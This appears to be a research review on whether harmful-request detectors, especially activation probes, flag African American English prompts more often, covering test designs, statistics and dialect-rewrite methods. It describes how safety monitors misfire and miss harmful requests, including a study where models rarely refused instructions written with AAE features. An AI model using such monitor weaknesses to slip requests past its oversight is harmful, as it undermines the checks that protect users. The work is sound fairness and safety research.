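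On average, the models labeled the AAE versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in that direction. For anger, the average difference was 15.3 points, and all 19 models showed a difference in the same direction, though it was statistically significant for only nine. With 20 pairs, the result for any single model is uncertain. The agreement between models is more convincing, but they probably share much of their training data, so they aren't 19 independent tests. Törnberg added the AAE features systematically, and real messages may contain fewer of them or use them differently.

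How much a gap of this size matters could depend on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose 10% of all prompts are in AAE, and a labeling model wrongly marks 9.1% of harmless AAE prompts as harmful but makes no other mistakes. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, AAE would make up about 11% of the prompts labeled harmful and 9% of those labeled harmless, which would hardly affect the probe. With 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless prompts, AAE would make up 53% of the prompts labeled harmful and still 9% of the rest. But toxicity is not the same as a harmful request, and Törnberg did not test whether models mislabel requests for help in this way.

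Labels could also be more biased if a developer asks a model which of two prompts is worse instead of asking about each prompt separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their Standard American English versions. The models tended to rate the AAE versions as less polite and more aggressive, and the differences were generally larger when the models saw both versions together.

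### Do models represent dialect?

Style can affect a probe only if d is nonzero, and there is strong evidence that it is. Yang gave nine open models reasoning problems in AAE and Standard American English, then trained a logistic regression to identify the dialect from the activations at the point where the model answers. It was at least 99% accurate for every model. Accuracy fell to between 86% and nearly 100% when the text was split into single characters instead of the usual word pieces, so the difference does not come only from how the models divide up unfamiliar spellings.

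Activations also reveal styles other than dialect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Llama 3.2 3B distinguished writing styles associated with women and men with 98.8% accuracy. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) reports a weaker signal, with 15% to 25% accuracy when using the activations for single tokens to distinguish 26 varieties of Arabic, compared with 3.8% by chance.

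The layer may also matter. Yang found that activations for matched texts started out dissimilar, became much more alike in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output. The style difference might therefore be smaller for a probe on a middle layer, but its effect on the score depends on its size relative to the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which Yang did not measure.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closest to measuring d itself. The researchers took 7,000 AAE tweets, had Gemini translate them into Standard American English, and calculated for each layer

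d = average of [ h(AAE version) − h(Standard American English version) ]

They scaled this vector to length 1 and added it to the activations of six open models at four selected layers. Without it, the models often preferred a Standard American English continuation even when the preceding text was in AAE. Adding the vector made them choose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. It also made them more likely to give both versions of a tweet the same sentiment label.

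So changing the direction changes what the model does, and the direction isn't just a way for a classifier to recognize AAE. This doesn't establish the derivation's assumption that every AAE sentence shifts the activations by the same vector, because an average exists even when individual shifts differ widely. The vector may contain differences in register as well as dialect, since one side consists of tweets and the other of Gemini's translations.

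### Does dialect overlap with harm?

A model can represent dialect without connecting it to harm. The evidence for a connection comes mostly from the judgments models make about speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They put AAE and Standard American English versions of a tweet into a sentence that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

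The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and on unpaired tweets, with consistent results. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When it was asked directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were with words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English.

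Hofmann and colleagues considered whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, explained the results, and found that neither did. Individual features such as habitual *be* were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked stronger stereotypes. Larger models showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5's overt statements about African Americans much more favorable than GPT-3's, but did not significantly change the associations with AAE.

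These models are now old, but the pattern persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found that ten models associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives about prospective tenants than they did Standard American English.

Words like "aggressive" and "suspicious" are closer to harm than most words, so w_content · d is plausibly above zero for AAE. But these experiments ask the model to judge a speaker, whereas a probe reads activations while the model processes a request. The model may form the judgment only when a prompt calls for it. Even if it always does so, judging a speaker rude is different from recognizing a request for help with a weapon, and the model could represent the two in unrelated directions. None of these studies measured the angle between an AAE direction and a harm direction.

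The overlap could also be negative. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models text-completion tasks on sensitive subjects, with the instruction written either in Standard American English or with AAE features. With the AAE instruction, the models almost never refused. That instruction was synthetic and differed in more than dialect, since it opened with "Yo" and asked for help. Refusal also differs from harmfulness, as the work behind Latent Guard found. But if AAE did move activations away from the harm direction, the probe would likely raise fewer false alarms for AAE speakers and miss more harmful requests in AAE, as in the last row of the earlier table.

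## Which measurements can separate style from intent?

To separate style from intent, researchers have to vary a request's style and what it asks for independently. This gives a two-by-two design, with harmless and harmful requests each written in a standard and a non-standard style. For the earlier question about bleach, the harmless pair would ask what the neighbor should avoid mixing, and the harmful pair would ask which mixture would injure him. Each pair would have one version in casual Standard American English and one in casual AAE.

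Each comparison between these texts answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests in Standard American English and in AAE | Change in the false-positive rate |
| Harmful requests in Standard American English and in AAE | Change in the true-positive rate |
| Harmless and harmful requests, both in AAE | Whether the detector can recognize harm in AAE |
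| Harmless requests in AAE and harmful ones in Standard American English | Whether one threshold can work for both dialects |

A study with only harmful requests can't give a false-positive rate, because every flag in it is correct. Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful requests in Standard American English and 90% in AAE. It may be especially good at recognizing harm in AAE, or it may give a higher score to everything in AAE, including harmless requests. Only testing harmless requests in both dialects could distinguish these explanations. Karne's main test used 647 requests at three levels of explicitness, all of them harmful, so it measures how wording affects what detectors miss, but not how often they would flag a harmless request worded just as bluntly.

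Testing only harmless requests can be just as misleading. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open text-based systems on hate speech tests in eleven languages. One system, a list of offensive words, flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, its best result in any language, but it also missed every implicitly hateful one. It matched nothing because the test sentences were in Latin script and the Hindi words on the list were in Devanagari.

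*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) varied both harmfulness and dialect to test filters that screen requests to image generators. It used 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English, and GPT-5.4 translated each into five other dialects, including AAE and Indian English. However, the harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the two sets also differ in topic. Schwarz matched harmful and harmless requests by topic but did not vary dialect. A stricter test would match topic and vary dialect, using four versions of each request, one harmful and one harmless in each of two dialects.

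### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest measures are the changes in the two rates:

ΔFPR = false-positive rate in AAE − false-positive rate in Standard American English

ΔTPR = true-positive rate in AAE − true-positive rate in Standard American English

These measures use only the totals. Because each request appears in both dialects, researchers can also look at what happens to each pair. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmless requests:

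| | Flagged in AAE | Not flagged in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged in Standard American English** | 50 | 10 |
| **Not flagged in Standard American English** | 30 | 910 |

The false-positive rate is 6% in Standard American English and 8% in AAE, so ΔFPR is 2 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes, is 4%. It is higher because it counts changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in ΔFPR.

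McNemar's test checks whether the flips go mostly one way. It ignores the 960 pairs that received the same verdict twice. If dialect had no systematic effect, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to flip in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.16% of the time. Treating the 2,000 texts as unrelated would raise that probability to about 8%, which most researchers would not count as significant. The formula is unreliable when only a few pairs flip, so Kim and colleagues calculated the exact coin-toss probability whenever there were fewer than 25 flips. For example, that probability is 12.5% for six flips in one direction and one in the other.

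Detectors can also change their verdicts for trivial reasons. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this background noise in guard models that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. They translated the user's instruction into five languages and kept everything else the guard read, including the proposed action, the same. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the English instruction. They then subtracted the rate at which the placebo changed verdicts from the rate for each language.

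The guard ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, 10.5 points more than under the placebo. Yet its false-positive rate fell by 5.3 points and its true-positive rate hardly changed. The flip rate, or share of verdicts that change, measures how sensitive a detector is to style, but researchers need the changes in false-positive and true-positive rates (ΔFPR and ΔTPR) to tell whether the detector wrongly flags more harmless cases or misses more harmful ones.

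### Measuring shifts in score

A verdict discards most of the information in a score. If the threshold is 0.45 and a rewrite raises a harmless request's score from 0.01 to 0.44, the verdict stays the same. The mean score shift captures such changes:

shift = average of [ score in AAE − score in Standard American English ] / SD

Here SD is the standard deviation of the detector's scores on ordinary harmless prompts. Dividing by it lets us compare detectors that use different scales. In this unit, Karne found that Latent Guard's threshold for one model was at 2.1. A shift of 0.5 would move an average harmless prompt about a quarter of the way to the threshold.

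A paired t-test can then check whether the mean shift differs from zero. Törnberg used one to compare how often language models answered "yes" about the two versions of each message. Some messages may seem more toxic than others in either dialect, but comparing each message only with its own rewrite removes this variation.

Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. If AAE raised half of the scores by one standard deviation and lowered the other half by the same amount, the mean shift would be zero, but many verdicts could change. Researchers therefore also need to report how much the shift varies, especially among harmless requests that already score close to the threshold.

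### How AUROC can miss over-flagging

If a style adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC within that style doesn't change, as in the invented example in the first section. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes calculating AUROC across groups as well, by comparing one group's harmless texts with everyone else's harmful ones.

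They tested an early version of Perspective on simple sentences containing identity terms. Among sentences with the word "homosexual", the AUROC was 0.98, so the classifier almost always scored toxic sentences above harmless ones. But when they compared harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences containing other terms, the AUROC was 0.43. The harmless sentence usually got the higher score, so no single threshold could have worked well for both groups.

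Even the cross-group AUROC can miss a shift in one group's scores. In a later version of Perspective, it was 1.0 for sentences with the word "black", to the precision reported. But by another measure that Borkan and colleagues proposed, harmless sentences with that word still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 82% of the time. A high enough threshold would flag no harmless sentences in either group, but a lower one could flag many more of those with "black" than of the others.

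AUROC also reflects every possible threshold, whereas a deployed detector uses only one, usually near the top of the range of harmless scores. Suppose 1% of a group's harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the other 99% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one harmful prompt flags at least 1% of the group's harmless ones. That is 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's full system flagged.

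Real probes show a similar mismatch between AUROC and performance at a strict threshold. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took a probe built on the base version of a small Gemma 3 model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe built on the instruction-tuned version. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the transferred probe caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the other probe.

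Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting performance at a low false-positive rate alongside AUROC. A study of dialect should also report each dialect's false-positive rate at the threshold the detector uses.

### How many prompts does a test need?

As the first section showed, an overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher one for a small group. This is also true when flags are very rare. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts are in AAE, and a detector flags 0.5% of those and 0.041% of the rest. The overall rate is

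0.02 × 0.5% + 0.98 × 0.041% ≈ 0.05%

A harmless prompt in AAE would be about 12 times as likely to trigger a flag, and AAE speakers would receive a fifth of all false alarms.

Smaller gaps are hard to detect even when developers measure each group separately, because flags are so rare. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of prompts needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

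The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, at 80%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.10%, n is about 47,000 harmless prompts per group. Even then, the detector would flag only about 24 prompts in one group and 47 in the other.

Testing the same requests in both styles helps, but not enough if researchers record only the verdicts. Even in the best case, where every request flagged in the first style is also flagged in the second, McNemar's test would need around 16,000 pairs because the verdict would differ in only one pair in 2,000.

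Comparing paired scores requires far fewer examples. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would double the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.10%. If the shift varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, a paired t-test would need about 50 pairs to detect the average shift with 80% power. If the variation were twice as large, the test would need about 200 pairs.

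The false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far from the average, so a significant shift doesn't establish that the rate has doubled. A developer could estimate the effect by adding the measured shift to each score in a large sample of ordinary traffic and counting how many more prompts cross the threshold. The developer would need to check that prompts with high scores shift as much as the rest.

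### Ruling out other explanations

A dialect might raise a detector's scores simply because the text looks unusual. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect prompt with a misspelled version of the original prompt. They measured how much the dialect prompt differed from the original in the embeddings of CLIP, a model that turns text into vectors, and adjusted the number of random typos until the misspelled version differed by about the same amount. They averaged the effect of the typos over five sets and subtracted it from the effect of the dialect. The remaining effect is harder to explain as a reaction to unusual text in general.

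But typos can also damage the words that a filter relies on. In one violent prompt, "grotesque, fleshy monster" became "grotgsque, flesy monster", and the filter's score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. For that filter, AAE raised the true-positive rate by 16.5 points while typos lowered it, so subtracting the typo effect raised the estimated effect of AAE to 20.2 points. The control is more convincing for harmless prompts, which contain fewer such words. To use it on an activation probe, researchers should match the typo and AAE versions by how much they change the activations that the probe reads, because an edit that moves a text far in CLIP's embeddings may not move it as far in another model.

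Typos also don't control for register. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards on English instructions in several other styles, including terse, polite and casual versions, to separate the effect of changing the language from that of changing the wording. For AAE, the closest equivalent control is a casual version in Standard American English, as in the earlier question about bleach.

A text-only baseline helps show why a probe has a dialect gap. Mishra and colleagues trained several such baselines on the same examples as their activation probes. One used words and two-word phrases, and the others used sentence embeddings from a separate model. If a baseline has the same gap as the probe, the training examples may be enough to explain it. If only the probe has the gap, the protected model's representation of dialect is a more likely cause.

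Harmful and harmless training examples can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all ended with a period, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca usually did not. A classifier could have separated the two almost perfectly from the last character, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt.

Researchers should set the threshold on ordinary traffic and keep it the same for every style, because choosing a new threshold for each style would hide the shift they are trying to measure. Karne set a single threshold using the 10,000 WildChat prompts described earlier and got similar results with prompts from a second collection. At a 1% false-positive rate, 100 of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold, but at 0.05% only five would, so a stricter detector would need a much larger sample. Schwarz instead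 chose thresholds that caught about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, which does not limit the number of false alarms.

When researchers split their data into training and test sets, all versions of a request should go in the same set. If the Standard American English version were in the training set and the AAE version in the test set, a classifier could assign the AAE version the label it had learned for that request. The measured dialect gap would then be smaller than the gap on new requests. Kim and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by original prompt, and Schwarz kept both requests in each matched pair together.

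Researchers also need to group versions of the same request when they estimate uncertainty. The three versions of each of the 647 requests are not independent, so Karne calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole requests rather than the 1,941 individual versions.

None of these controls can tell whether a style affects the probe's measure of harm or the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues devised a test that could help, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, they calculated

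Π = AUROC(A's scores, A's refusals) + AUROC(B's scores, B's refusals) − 1

Each AUROC measures how well a model's probe predicts that model's own refusals. If both probes measured the same property of the request, they would rank the prompts identically. Because the two models made opposite decisions on every prompt, that ranking would predict B's refusals as badly as it predicted A's well, and Π would be zero. Scores based directly on each model's probability of refusing gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49. If a probe's Π is in that range, a difference in its score between dialects may reflect only a difference in how likely the model is to refuse.

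### Comparing several dialects at once

Studies of many dialects or languages often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This number is biased upward, because some group will have the highest error rate by chance even if the detector treats all of them equally. Sabadin and colleagues simulated detectors with a true error rate of 10% in every group and calculated the average gap, in percentage points:

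| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten groups of 100 cases each, a study would on average find a gap of 9.2 points where none exists.

The usual confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, and in the simulations the intervals never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

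Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times, keeping each group's size the same, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Researchers can then report how far the observed gap exceeds that. Smaller gaps require larger samples to detect. At a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group are enough to detect a rate 10 points higher in one group with 80% power, but a 5-point difference requires about 800. Each group needs that many harmless cases and that many harmful ones.

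These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but many test sets contain sentences built from the same template. The implicit hate sentences in the eleven-language test came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled whole templates.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model, flagged harmless sentences at rates that differed by 11.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 11.6 points, so this was no evidence of unequal treatment. The gap in the share of implicit hate it missed was 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance.

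## How are style rewrites made, and when can they be trusted?

A test that compares two versions of a request is fair only if both ask for the same thing and the rewritten one resembles what people write. Researchers call the rewritten version a counterfactual style rewrite, and they produce it by applying grammatical rules, using a language model, or asking native speakers to write it.

### Rules

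In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) turned linguists' descriptions of English dialects into software. They wrote rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE, an atlas that records how common each feature is in 75 varieties of English. The rules cover 50 dialects. The software analyzes the grammar of each sentence and applies a rule only where it finds the structure that the rule changes. It always applies features that are obligatory in the chosen dialect, applies rare ones 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time, and never applies features that the atlas doesn't record for that dialect.

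Rules take almost no compute to run, and a researcher can switch single features on and off to see which one changes a score. But the rules cover only grammar. Ziems and colleagues left out vocabulary because it doesn't follow general rules.

Seventy-two native speakers of ten dialects checked the rules by looking for mistakes in 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules they covered, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none was below 81%. Errors add up when several rules change the same sentence. If each change is right 95% of the time, a sentence with eight changes is entirely right only about 66% of the time. Among converted reading-comprehension questions, 82.7% were correct for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English, which has more features. The check was more limited for AAE because only one of the 72 people spoke its urban variety.

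### Language models

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions from 12 benchmarks in five dialects, including AAE, with three example translations per dialect from the same atlas as a guide. This method costs a small fee per text, but it can change vocabulary and idiom as well as grammar, and it can convert text that the rules cannot. On one set of yes/no questions, Multi-VALUE completed all of the conversions into AAE but only 35.5% of those into Chicano English.

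Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose GPT-4o's rewrites over Multi-VALUE's at least 95% of the time on every benchmark. GPT-4o also strongly preferred them, but that means little by itself because the rewrites were its own.

Gupta and colleagues then discarded any rewrite that shared too many word sequences with the original. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also removes text with only a few dialect features, which people also write. For one logic test, the filter removed 74% of the Indian English versions but only 0.4% of the AAE ones. Kim and colleagues used the same protocol with GPT-5.4 to audit image filters, but skipped this step.

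Language models also make changes that the dialect doesn't require. In one of Kim and colleagues' harmful prompts, "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in the AAE version. That adds a mild swear word, and swearing alone can raise a text classifier's score. The translating model may also refuse to rewrite harmful prompts, a problem specific to safety research. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 had translated into all five dialects, so their test set may lack some of the most harmful ones.

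Models also use some dialect features much more or less often than people do. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write imitation AAE tweets and compared them with real ones. GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* about twice as often as people did, and Llama 3 8B about a tenth as often. GPT-4o mini used *ain't* half as often as people did, and Llama more than three times as often. When the models imitated interviews with AAE speakers, they often brought up poverty, gangs and absent fathers. Translation leaves less room for invented content than these free-writing tasks, but the same tendencies could still affect its grammar and word choice.

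### Native speakers

Native speakers can get both grammar and vocabulary right, but their time is expensive and few collections exist. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no dataset contains disinformation originally written by people in a non-standard English dialect. Human writers can also make mistakes, such as adding a detail or making a casual sentence more formal, and each knows only some varieties of a dialect.

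Starting from real dialect text can help, because any translation errors are then on the standard side. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) combined two collections with 2,365 pairs of texts, most of them real AAE tweets that people had translated into Standard American English.

Correcting a machine's output takes less work than writing from scratch. Ziems and colleagues had speakers of Chicano and Indian English fix or remove the errors in machine-converted questions. But people correcting a text may keep phrases they would never have chosen themselves.

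These invented versions of a harmless question illustrate what each method might produce for AAE:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | My uncle is always cleaning his rifle, and he doesn't have any oil left. What is safe to use instead? |
| Rules | My uncle be always cleaning his rifle, and he don't have no oil left. What safe to use instead? |
| Language model | My uncle always be cleanin' his rifle, an' he ain't got no damn oil left. What's safe to use instead? |
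| Native speaker | My uncle always be cleaning his rifle and he ain't got no oil left. What he can use that's safe? |

The rules mechanically drop *is* from the last question. The language model adds respellings and a swear word, and the native speaker rephrases the whole question.

### A faulty rewrite

Mire and colleagues also generated AAE automatically, to test reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They applied ten grammar rules from a predecessor of Multi-VALUE, then ten that respell words to reflect pronunciation. The rules changed "What is identity theft?" to "What identity theft?" AAE speakers can leave out *is*, but the new version could also mean "Which identity theft are you talking about?"

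The conversion garbled the reply more. In a definition of identity theft, "details" became "deatals", "birth" became "buth", and "types" became "tops", which is a different word. One reward model scored the definition above a refusal in Standard American English, but scored the refusal higher after the conversion. The change may be due to AAE or to the garbled text, and we can't tell which from this example.

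The weakness was already visible when AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

### What automatic checks miss

Lucas and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert disinformation datasets into 50 dialects, producing about 208,000 rewrites. That was far too many to read, so they computed several similarity scores and kept the 93.7% of rewrites that passed a threshold on each. One of these scores, BERTScore, compares BERT's representations of the original and the rewrite.

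Such scores come from models trained mostly on standard English, so they may be too low for valid dialect, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. A rewrite that changes nothing also gets a perfect score. The higher average BERTScore for Chicano English (0.95, compared with 0.69 for Colloquial Singapore English) therefore doesn't show that the Chicano rewrites were better.

Chicano English nevertheless had the lowest pass rate, at 71.4%. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the scores count subtle dialect differences as errors. A simpler explanation is that some thresholds are meant to remove rewrites that hardly differ from the original. In Ziems and colleagues' reading-comprehension data, the Chicano English rules left 78% of questions unchanged.

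Lucas and colleagues also measured feature accuracy. A language model listed every change in a rewrite and checked it against eWAVE, and the score is the share of changes that match a valid dialect feature. It averaged about 0.20 when a person had written the original text and 0.10 when an AI had. (Multi-VALUE made the rewrites in both cases.)

If these scores are accurate, 80% to 90% of the changes were not genuine features of the dialect. That is hard to reconcile with the native speakers' approval of the rules, especially as Multi-VALUE makes only changes that the atlas supports. The rules may go wrong more often on news and social media posts than on the sentences those speakers saw. One of the paper's examples of a valid change turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which changes the meaning from one democracy to several. The language model checking the changes may also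 have failed to recognize many valid features.

The 0.10 is also doubtful because the paper's figures for individual dialects in AI-generated text, such as 0.19 for Indian English and 0.33 for Aboriginal English, are on the whole too high to average 0.10. Native speakers could settle much of the doubt about the rewrites by judging a few hundred of the disputed changes. Until then, faulty rewrites remain a possible explanation for part of the drop in detection that DIA-HARM reports.

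Kim and colleagues used a different check, back-translation. They had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect prompt back into Standard American English, then compared the result with the original using two toxicity scorers and one measure of meaning. The differences were negligible. Because both texts are in standard English, the scorers' own dialect bias can't distort the comparison.

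Back-translation is good at catching lost content. If a rewrite dropped the syringes from a prompt about drug use, they would be missing from the back-translation too. But a capable model also repairs mistakes. It would probably turn "What identity theft?" back into "What is identity theft?", and "tired as hell" back into "exhausted", so both rewrites would pass the check even though the detector receives the uncorrected versions.

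### Review by native speakers

Human review can catch these faults, but reading thousands of rewrites takes time. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, reduced the reading by building 14,440 AAE requests for advice on health, salaries and the law from 546 reusable components, such as a symptom or a closing question. GPT-5 nano translated the components, and one native AAE speaker checked every one for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions, correcting two. An automatic comparison confirmed that the translated requests kept every number.

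With a single reviewer, we can't know how often a second AAE speaker would have disagreed. Some accepted changes also go beyond grammar. "Chicago" became "Chi-Town", and "bruising" became "bruizin'", where the *z* stands for the same sound as the original *s*. A detector that reacts to the nickname or the odd spelling could appear to be reacting to AAE.

Two errors in 546 is a rate of 0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 1.33%. Even so few faults can matter if a detector rarely flags harmless texts. Suppose nobody had corrected the errors, 1.33% of the rewrites were faulty, and a detector flagged half of those and 1% of all other texts. Its false-positive rate on the rewrites would be

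0.9867 × 1% + 0.0133 × 50% ≈ 1.65%

The rate would rise by about two-thirds even if dialect had no effect. Researchers can guard against this by asking native speakers to read every pair whose verdict changed, since these pairs are usually a small part of the test set. Mixing in pairs whose verdict stayed the same would keep the readers from knowing which verdicts changed.

### When style changes the request

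Even a fluent rewrite may change the meaning of a request. For example, "Which common medications are dangerous in combination?" might be rewritten as "what pills will mess you up if you mix em". The second version is more casual, but a reader might also suspect that its writer wants the effect rather than a warning. If so, a detector that scores it higher is correctly responding to the change in meaning.

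Tonneau and colleagues point out that dialect often varies with register and formality. Their AAE requests had a lower reading grade level, a score based on word and sentence length. Grade level helped predict all three models' answers on all three kinds of advice, so part of an apparent dialect effect may come from simpler wording. Dialect and grade level are hard to separate completely, because leaving out a word such as *is* also changes the grade level.

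Dialect grammar also carries meaning. In AAE, *be* marks a habit, so a translator who replaces every *is* with *be* would turn "He is mixing bleach", which usually describes a single event, into "He be mixing bleach", which means he does it regularly. "He mixing bleach" would be closer to the original.

The last example also suggests that this objection is weaker for dialect than for register. AAE has its own way of describing a single event, so a competent speaker can usually find an AAE equivalent for a sentence in Standard American English, whereas a blunt request and a polite one may never be quite equivalent. The objection applies most directly to explicitness, because stating an aim more plainly gives the reader more information about it.

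Researchers can check an individual pair by showing each reader only one version and asking what the writer wants to know and why. If the descriptions match, and a good answer to one version would also serve the other, a large difference in score is hard to justify. The existing reviews don't do this. Gupta and colleagues had native speakers rate 120 translations for faithfulness, fluency and formality, with averages above 6 out of 7 for every dialect, but didn't ask them what the writer seemed to intend.

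At least some of the readers should speak the dialect. People who associate AAE with aggression might see a threat in the AAE version that AAE speakers would not. If researchers then dropped the pair because its two versions "meant different things", they would remove the kind of case that the test should catch.

### Comparing rewrites with real text

Results on rewrites are more convincing if they also hold for text that people wrote. Ziems and colleagues compared their automatic conversions with versions that native speakers had corrected. A BERT model trained on Standard American English lost 6.4 points on the automatic Indian English questions and 4.9 points on the corrected ones. RoBERTa lost 5.7 and 4.1 points. The automatic conversions correctly showed a drop in performance but exaggerated it by about a third, probably because they contained more dialect features than some people use.

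Results on machine-made and human-translated pairs agreed less in Mire and colleagues' study. All 17 reward models favored Standard American English on the machine-made pairs, but the results on the human-translated pairs were mixed. The quality of the rewrites may not be the only reason, since one set consisted of prompts with replies and the other mostly of tweets.

Mire and colleagues also scored both sets with Blodgett and colleagues' word-based dialect model. Machine conversion raised the prompts' average AAE score only from 0.12 to 0.15. The real AAE texts scored 0.39 and their standard translations 0.19. The model misses most changes in grammar, but the low score shows that the converted prompts kept a largely standard vocabulary.

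Real text, unlike a rewrite, has no matched version to control for topic or swearing unless someone translates it. To test an activation probe, researchers could collect requests that AAE speakers have sent to chatbots and have people translate them into Standard American English. They could then calculate the average shift in activations between the two versions and compare it with the shift that machine-made rewrites produce. A low cosine similarity between the two shifts would mean that the rewrites affect the model differently from real AAE.

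## Can probes tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic?

Probes are usually trained on harmful and harmless requests from unrelated collections, and these probes mostly can't tell the two apart when the topic is the same. They tend either to flag harmless requests that share a topic or phrasing with harmful ones, or to miss many harmful ones. Probes trained on closely matched requests do much better, so the activations seem to contain information that probes don't learn to use from the usual training examples.

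Dialect causes a false alarm only when it pushes a harmless request's score over the threshold. Harmless questions about drugs, weapons or hacking probably already score closest to the threshold, so dialect may be more likely to get them flagged.

### Harmful phrasing, harmless request

In a paper published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes, on the last-layer activations of each prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

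New collections were much harder. The researchers trained probes on harmless Alpaca instructions and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench and on harmless ones from Dolly, another set of everyday instructions. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged, with ranges covering the seven models:

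| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

The probes missed most of the harmful prompts. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. Using the first or a middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem.

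The form of the prompts may explain this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands. A probe could have done well in training partly by flagging questions. It would then miss harmful commands and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly, which is roughly what happened.

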